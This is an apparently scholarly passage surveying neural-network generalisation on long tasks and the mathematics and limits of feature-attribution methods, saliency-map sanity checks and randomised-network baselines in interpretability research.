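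Another experiment chained four tasks together, so that solving one unlocked the next. The trained model solved 97.5% of these tasks when given them individually. If its errors were independent, it should have completed at least 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. After further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting this strategy in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. Something about doing the tasks in one continuous run made each task harder, and training the model to hand the rest to a fresh copy removed part of that difficulty.

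The whole system generalises in these experiments. The network writes code that still works on a longer input, which is an achievement, but the loop in that code then handles any length without the network's help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gives a clearer example. Its networks learned to operate an external memory from demonstrations of long addition with five-digit numbers, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. One of them was an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that failed on SCAN's longer commands.

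Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably see this as support for their view, since the part of the system that guarantees generalisation is a classical program with symbols and rules. Their opponents could answer that a trained network wrote the program. Someone who wants to know whether a product will cope with longer documents needs to know how well the whole system performs. But the harness confounds claims about what neural networks can learn to represent, so researchers should report results with and without it.

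### Benchmark failures and frontier achievements

Newer models still fail many long tasks. *LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Frontier models can do each step separately, but the steps depend on one another and can require hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Developers have since released much stronger models. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Their average scores are much higher, at 77.4% and 73.1%, so many failed attempts got a good part of the work right. These results are for each model combined with a harness.

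AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. A low benchmark score doesn't show that these systems can't carry out long chains of reasoning.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they measure different things. A benchmark usually measures the share of problems a system gets right in one run. In mathematics, a system can fail thousands of times and still succeed with one valid proof. Proof checkers and software tests also catch mistakes, which raises the chance of recovering from them, a chance Dziri and colleagues assumed to be tiny. Even a brilliant proof doesn't establish systematicity, because the same system may still fail on simple variations of the problem.

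Similar unevenness appears within mathematics. Park and colleagues studied a model trained by reinforcement learning to write formal proofs and found the same preference as in Countdown. The model favoured proofs that divide the work evenly between subproblems and avoided those that leave the hardest part until after it has committed to a plan.

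## How attribution methods work and what theorems say about them

The tests described so far measure only a model's answers, and right answers may not show whether the model used a shortcut. Attribution methods are the most common tool for checking this. Different methods often give very different scores for the same output, and researchers have proved that some of the most popular scores can't be used to answer questions that people regularly apply them to.

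In the formulas below, f(x) is one number that the network produces for an input x, such as its score for "cow", and x_i is the value of feature i.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay the same. For an image, the features are pixels, and a saliency map can show the size of the gradient at each one. Computing all the gradients takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

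A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

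IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Both numbers are correct. The gradient is 0 because a small change at x = 2 does not change the output, and integrated gradients give 1 because moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

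### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion removes a feature and measures how much the output falls:

occlusion_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

For images, occlusion usually means sliding a grey patch across the picture and recording how the output changes at each position. This needs no access to the network's internals, but it can miss features when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Suppose a cow classifier computes max(a, b), where a is the evidence for grass and b is the evidence for a cow's shape. For a cow in a meadow, both are 1 and the output is 1. Covering the grass gives max(0, 1) = 1, and covering the cow gives max(1, 0) = 1. Occlusion therefore assigns zero to both features, and a user would not learn that grass alone is enough for the answer "cow".

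Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Starting from the baseline, one adds the features one at a time and records how much each raises the output, then averages over every possible order. If grass comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the cow's shape adds nothing. In the other order, the shape gets the 1 and the grass gets nothing. The average is ½ for each. In general,

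φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Occlusion uses only the orders in which i comes last.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2^d sets of features. This is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features, so programs estimate them by sampling. A network also can't run with a feature left out, so SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning, usually defines v(S) as the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take values from reference data.

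### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME switches random sets of features off, records the network's output for each altered input, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features that are still on. The weights in that sum are the scores. Altered inputs that are closer to the original count for more in the fit:

minimise Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered input, π(z) is its weight in the fit, g is the simple formula, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. The grass-and-cow example has four versions, because each of its two inputs is either on or off. Without a penalty, LIME gives ½ to each input if all four versions have equal weight. If each input that is off divides a version's weight by ten, LIME gives each input about 0.09. With one choice of weights, the fit gives exactly the Shapley values, and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP uses this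 to estimate them.

Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks. A layer in such a network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the maps A^k from a late layer and computes

w_k = average over the grid of ∂f/∂A^k

map = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A^k)

If a feature map responds to grass and higher values in it raise the "cow" score, its weight is positive and the result highlights the grass. The map's grid is much coarser than the image, so the result shows regions instead of individual pixels. The values in the result don't add up to the model's output.

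The table compares the other methods on the two small examples, with baselines of zero and no penalty in LIME.

| Method | What the score measures | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 | max(a, b) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | effect of a tiny change | 0 | undefined |
| Integrated gradients | share of the change along a straight line from the baseline | 1 | undefined |
| Occlusion | loss when one feature goes and the rest stay | 1 | 0 and 0 |
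| LIME | weight in a simple formula fitted to altered inputs | 1 | equal, from 0 to ½ each |
| Shapley | average gain over all orders of adding features | 1 | ½ and ½ |

The two entries are undefined because max(a, b) has a kink wherever a = b, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it. The other disagreements are not errors. Occlusion is the right method for finding out whether removing the grass would change this answer, and it correctly gives zero, but it is the wrong method for finding out whether grass can contribute at all.

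### Axioms

Nobody knows the right attribution for a real network in advance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that for years researchers mostly compared saliency maps by eye. This practice favours plausible maps, whether or not they are faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues considered experiments but couldn't find one that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

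| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero |
| Dummy | A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero |
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores |
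| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores |

The gradient violates sensitivity in the first example, and occlusion violates completeness in the second because its scores add up to 0 rather than 1. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backward from layer to layer, and Sundararajan and colleagues showed that they can violate implementation invariance.

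Integrated gradients satisfy all six. Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, they are the only one that satisfies symmetry. A separate theorem shows that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline also satisfy the six axioms, so these theorems do not single out one method. For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

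Implementation invariance also limits what an attribution method can explain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom by arguing that scores might otherwise reflect the network's architecture. But a method that obeys it must give identical explanations for two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal routes. Such a method can describe which inputs an output depends on, but not the process inside the network, and describing that process is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness.

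### The impossibility theorem

A score can satisfy the axioms without being useful for a particular purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines one common purpose, which is predicting what the model would do if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

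Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Their version of linearity concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each feature, and it requires each feature's score to be what it would be if that function were the whole model. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some probability outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
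- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration within that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Moderately large neural networks usually meet this condition.

The user sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity here are the probabilities of recognising each hypothesis when it is true, measured on the worst-case model. The theorem is

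specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So without more knowledge of the model, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

For example, let x be an applicant's income in some unit, with a baseline of 0. Model A computes x/2. Model B computes x up to 1.5 and 3 − x above that. Both models output 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give income a score of 1 in both. But a slightly higher income raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that score.

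The gradient is ½ for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them. It violates completeness, but it is the right tool for sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP are unreliable here because they use a distant baseline and scores that add up, two features that seemed to be improvements.

A worst-case theorem might apply only to models that never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score gave the wrong direction for the output at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output on average, and if the output was unusually sensitive to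 that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method was comparable to guessing.

The results on tabular data are strong evidence that the problem affects ordinary networks. The image results are less informative about saliency maps, because the experiment changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually use a map to find an important region.

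### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. It doesn't show that the scores divide up f(x) − f(x′) incorrectly, and it doesn't cover the gradient, occlusion or LIME in general. Some later papers describe the theorem incorrectly. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

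It also allows for exceptions when the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for instance, most methods describe it correctly. And the questions themselves remain answerable, because anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Trying n random values never raises a false alarm and finds the effect with probability

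1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials find it 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. With ten features and the same settings, reaching just over 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the pessimistic result to more methods and identified conditions under which it doesn't hold. They represent what the user knows about the model as a class of functions it could be. Seeing the output at one point rules out some of these functions. An explanation is informative if it narrows the rest enough to restrict the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other points. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative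 if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative for simpler classes. For example, gradients are informative for functions with limited slope and curvature, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees.

An explanation is much more informative when it comes with a guarantee of smoothness. The gradient is an example. Knowing that a function's slope is 2 at one point puts no limit on its output half a unit away if the function can bend arbitrarily sharply. But if its second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, the output there must have changed by between 0.875 and 1.125. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the gradient for small changes, but how small the changes must be depends on how sharply the function bends, which can't be determined from the gradient alone.

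Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking of them cannot be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. If two features are strongly correlated, a network or tree model can rely on either, and a different random seed may change which one it uses. Two equally good models can then rank the features in opposite orders, and no single ranking can match both. In their tests, averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models made changes of order rare, but left some features tied. The attribution for a single model can still be correct, because the two models rely on different features, but a report that treats one model's ranking as a fact about the data is mistaken.

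### Stating the question

The usual reply to these results is that an attribution is sound when its user states precisely what it measures. Sarpong and Commey develop this reply in their taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026). They argue that every method depends on choices users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the way of altering inputs, and, for methods that pass scores back through the layers, the quantity those layers preserve.

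Changing the baseline can greatly change the attributions. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients give ½ to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), they give 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, since x_i − x′_i is zero. A map for a black cow would leave out the cow's darkest parts, however much the network relied on them. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead, but the attributions still depend on that choice. The average image in a large photo collection is a uniform grey, so pixels of that grey would score zero.

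The choice of path affects the scores because a path can cross regions that have little to do with the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a small bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle while computing the scores at one fixed point. The bump was always far from that point, but the integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the point.

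SHAP scores depend heavily on how the method fills in missing features. Suppose a model's output is a, and a second feature b always equals a in the data, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. For an input with a = b = 1, the output is ½ above average. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, a gets ½ and b gets 0. If it uses only values that fit the known ones, then knowing b reveals a, and each feature gets ¼. In Rudin's recidivism example, the second method could therefore give race a non-zero score even if the model never uses race, because race correlates with features that the model does use.

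The first definition has a different drawback, which is that it mixes feature values from different people or images and so creates combinations that may never occur in reality. The earlier tests of compositional generalisation showed that a network can perform very badly on new combinations, so a SHAP value may partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive in use. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this. Its designers built a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

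Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only when both methods make the same choices. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they consider much of this disagreement unsurprising. As a remedy, they propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions, which includes the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the known ways the method fails.

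The choice of method can also change which model looks better. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared how much the saliency maps of three chest X-ray networks changed during fine-tuning, using only images that every network classified correctly before and after. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3's maps overlapped most (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201's maps overlapped most (0.69 against 0.64).

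Stating every choice behind a score makes it reproducible, but not necessarily useful. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic, like an average, that reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. A statistic is useful only if people know which ordinary question it answers. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction, which most people can understand. "Which features were important?" is too vague to have one answer, and methods that give conflicting scores can't all be measuring the same intuitive idea of importance. A feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features is precisely defined, but a loan applicant has little use for it.

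The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, but users still have to choose a method that fits their question. If they want to know what a particular change would do, running the model on the changed input is often better than any general attribution.

### Models that need no added explanation

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models people can read directly. The impossibility theorem strengthens her case against explaining black boxes, since even a perfectly computed SHAP value can mislead a person about what the model would do.

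Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe several kinds of readable model. In a falling rule list, each if-then rule carries a lower risk than the one before it, so a doctor can stop at the first rule that fits the patient. A risk score adds up small whole numbers for a few features. A generalised additive model has, in its simplest form, the formula

f(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s_p(x_p)

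where each s is a curve that one can plot. For this kind of model, all complete and linear methods agree. They give feature j the value of its curve at x_j minus the curve's average over the baseline. The plot is still more useful than the score, because a plot of models A and B would show at once that one rises at an income of 2 and the other falls. An extended version that also allows pairs of features to interact predicted pneumonia risk about as well as models nobody can read, and helped its makers find misleading patterns in the data.

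Researchers dispute whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Günther and colleagues note that added explanations appeal to people partly because they work with any model. Falling rule lists can perform worse because their form is restricted, as their designers acknowledge, though they say the loss is often small.

Correlated features are also a problem for readable models. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem is especially severe for the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero to keep a model short. Given two nearly interchangeable features, the lasso can put all the weight on one, and retraining can change which one. A reader can see exactly which features the model uses but might wrongly conclude that the other feature is irrelevant to the outcome.

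Rudin's case for readable models is strong for tables of meaningful features, especially in courts and hospitals. For such data, developers should at least try a readable model before settling for a black box. The main limit of her proposal is that for images and long texts there is often no readable model of similar accuracy, so the practical choice is usually between a black box with an explanation and one without.

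## Tests that randomise the network

An attribution is supposed to show what a trained network relies on. Replacing all the network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so its saliency maps should change. A map that stays the same can't be used to find out what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers still disagree about how much the results show.

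### The two sanity checks

The first test randomises the weights. Adebayo and colleagues began with the top layer, which produces the output, and worked down until every layer was random. After each step they computed a new map for the same picture. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. If a map reflects the real relationship between pictures and labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

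The weight test used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The label test used only the small networks.

They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which show whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. One uses the signed scores, and the other uses absolute values, so that strong evidence against "cow" counts the same as strong evidence for it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero on all four.

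The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they gave almost the same maps when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, guided backpropagation's maps were virtually indistinguishable from those for a completely random network. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as important. The results depended partly on how similarity was measured. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

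The results for integrated gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, depended on whether the signs were kept. With signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but with absolute values it stayed high. The outline of a bird was still visible in the absolute-value maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so even a random gradient produces a noisy copy of the picture.

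Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They explained the resemblance with a network of one layer, which slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

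∂f/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+m) × w_km, with k and m running from −1 to 1

where w is the filter and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, a has the same value at every position, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter therefore draws outlines too, and a person who sees the outline of a cow may take it for evidence that the network recognised the cow.

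### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* to an early version of this work, which had reported that integrated gradients barely changed. One of the two causes they found was shared zeros, which inflate the correlation. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always score zero with a black baseline. Even two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they have zeros in the same half of their positions.

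When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the value for two random gradients multiplied by the same image. When they included all the pixels but kept the signs, it fell to zero.

The full 2018 paper reports correlations with and without signs, which largely settles the disagreement about numbers, but visualising the scores is still a problem. Sundararajan and Taly blame the practice of drawing absolute values and recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, but they agree that visualisation needs more work. Adebayo and colleagues drew the two signs in different colours and still thought that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

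### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks could have caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. If even a random network responds mainly to the digit, a correct map highlights the digit both before and after randomisation, so the similarity does not show a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, since most show one centred object.

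In statistical terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the experimenter uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of a picture x as an average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t P(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)]

Here S(x; M) is the map for network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that a picture like x comes from task t. The 2018 test measured the difference in brackets for only one ordinary task.

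They then designed tasks that should require a trained network to use something other than the whole object. In the first, they randomly chose half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that its task required.

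The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, only one of which determined the label. After a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. Before fine-tuning, its maps highlighted both, as did those for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed equally well in these experiments.

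This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the method useful for ordinary photographs, where a user could get much the same map from an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye instead of measuring their similarity, and did not repeat the label test.

The result also depends on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three systems that locate objects in photographs. They inspected the maps for 15 detections and scored how strongly each method responded to randomisation, with a maximum of 7. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero. Guided backpropagation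 differs from the plain gradient only at those units, so the two methods are the same on that network.

### What survives randomisation from the top

Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly when researchers randomise the network, but they beat the gradient and integrated gradients when researchers cover the regions that each map marks as important. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two faults in the randomisation test that could explain this conflict.

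One is the measure of similarity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score while explaining nothing. In deep networks the gradient varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise, so its good result may owe something to this fault.

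The other is the order of randomisation. While the lower layers are still intact, one can write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x), θ)

where φ is the trained lower part and g is the upper part with random weights θ. If φ ignores a patch of grass, then f ignores it too, whatever g does. A faithful map must give that patch a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, an older image network. After they randomised everything above its twelfth layer, a lake and a lawn remained unimportant in the maps, while the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick remained visible.

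Strong signals also tend to keep outweighing weak ones after randomisation. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two equally numerous groups of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. If a network's output changes only in part, a faithful map should not change completely.

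These are good reasons not to rank methods by how fast their maps change. They are less convincing as a defence of guided backpropagation, because its maps were still almost the same at the last step of the 2018 test, when no trained layers remained. Binder and colleagues accept that destroying the weights should alter the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

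### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix these faults with two new versions of the test. The "smooth" version randomises from the bottom up and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. This made gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18 and from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so this noise explains only a small part of the differences.

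The "efficient" version compares the trained network only with a completely random one, and it measures complexity instead of similarity. A program sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes their entropy, ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. The result is

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) ÷ ξ_trained

A random network should give a more disordered map than the trained network, so q should be positive. A method that always returns noise has a q of about zero, because its maps are equally disordered for both networks.

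Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten attribution methods. The ranking differed greatly from the original test's, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. No method was consistently best. All ten responded to randomisation to some degree, but in some settings Grad-CAM and two other methods ranked slightly below random scores.

They also checked how reliable each test was by examining whether its results stayed stable after slight disturbances and changed after severe ones. In all 16 settings, one of the new versions beat the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. The highest score was 0.74 out of 1. Another weakness of the efficient version is that its histogram doesn't record positions. If the highlighted area moved from the cow to the grass but kept the same mix of scores, q would be zero.

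### What a pass and a failure establish

A failed test applies only to the combination of method, network and task that was tested. If guided backpropagation gives the same map of an X-ray for a trained and a random network, that map cannot be used to find out what the network learned in training or to look for a fault in it. Chaszczewicz, following Yona and Greenfeld, warns against concluding that the method never responds to the weights. The failure may only show that, in that case, the network's architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

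Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A method that highlighted the least important pixels could pass as easily as one that highlighted the most important. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and other evidence is needed to show that the map is faithful.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Some places passed by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

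*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it extends far beyond saliency maps. In the paper's example, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained version of BERT, a transformer for text, with random weights. They then checked whether its internal activations tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Several components of the activations correlated with the answer at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, also predicted the answer better than chance.

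A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, since about one in 20 unrelated components will pass that threshold by chance. The probe's success is a harder problem because it is not due to chance. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors are common in hostile reviews. A researcher who compared the probe's accuracy only with guessing might then credit the network with what the probe learned. The paper cites similar findings for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, and for circuits.

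### Random networks as a baseline

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and see whether the trained one does better. With B random copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, the p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four copies match the trained network.

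The researchers tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, so only their later layers were random. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, and by the end they were clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore added some geographical structure in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

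BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result on film reviews. Its later layers showed a growing, though not significant, advantage over the random copies, and the task was poorly suited to telling them apart because individual words reveal so much about a review's sentiment. Yona and Greenfeld had found the same difficulty with digits on a black background. Randomising the weights destroys what a network learned but still lets a lot of information about the input through, so researchers need tasks that can't be solved with that information alone.

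Other baselines randomise one block of layers, to test what that block contributes, or use a partly trained copy of the network, to test whether a finding depends on the later stages of training. Some of these need no more than one extra run of the network.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
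|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected test | Chance correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A weighted sum of features, for a network whose features interact strongly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two routes through a network, each sufficient for the answer |
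| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment from the activations, so the network is said to compute it |

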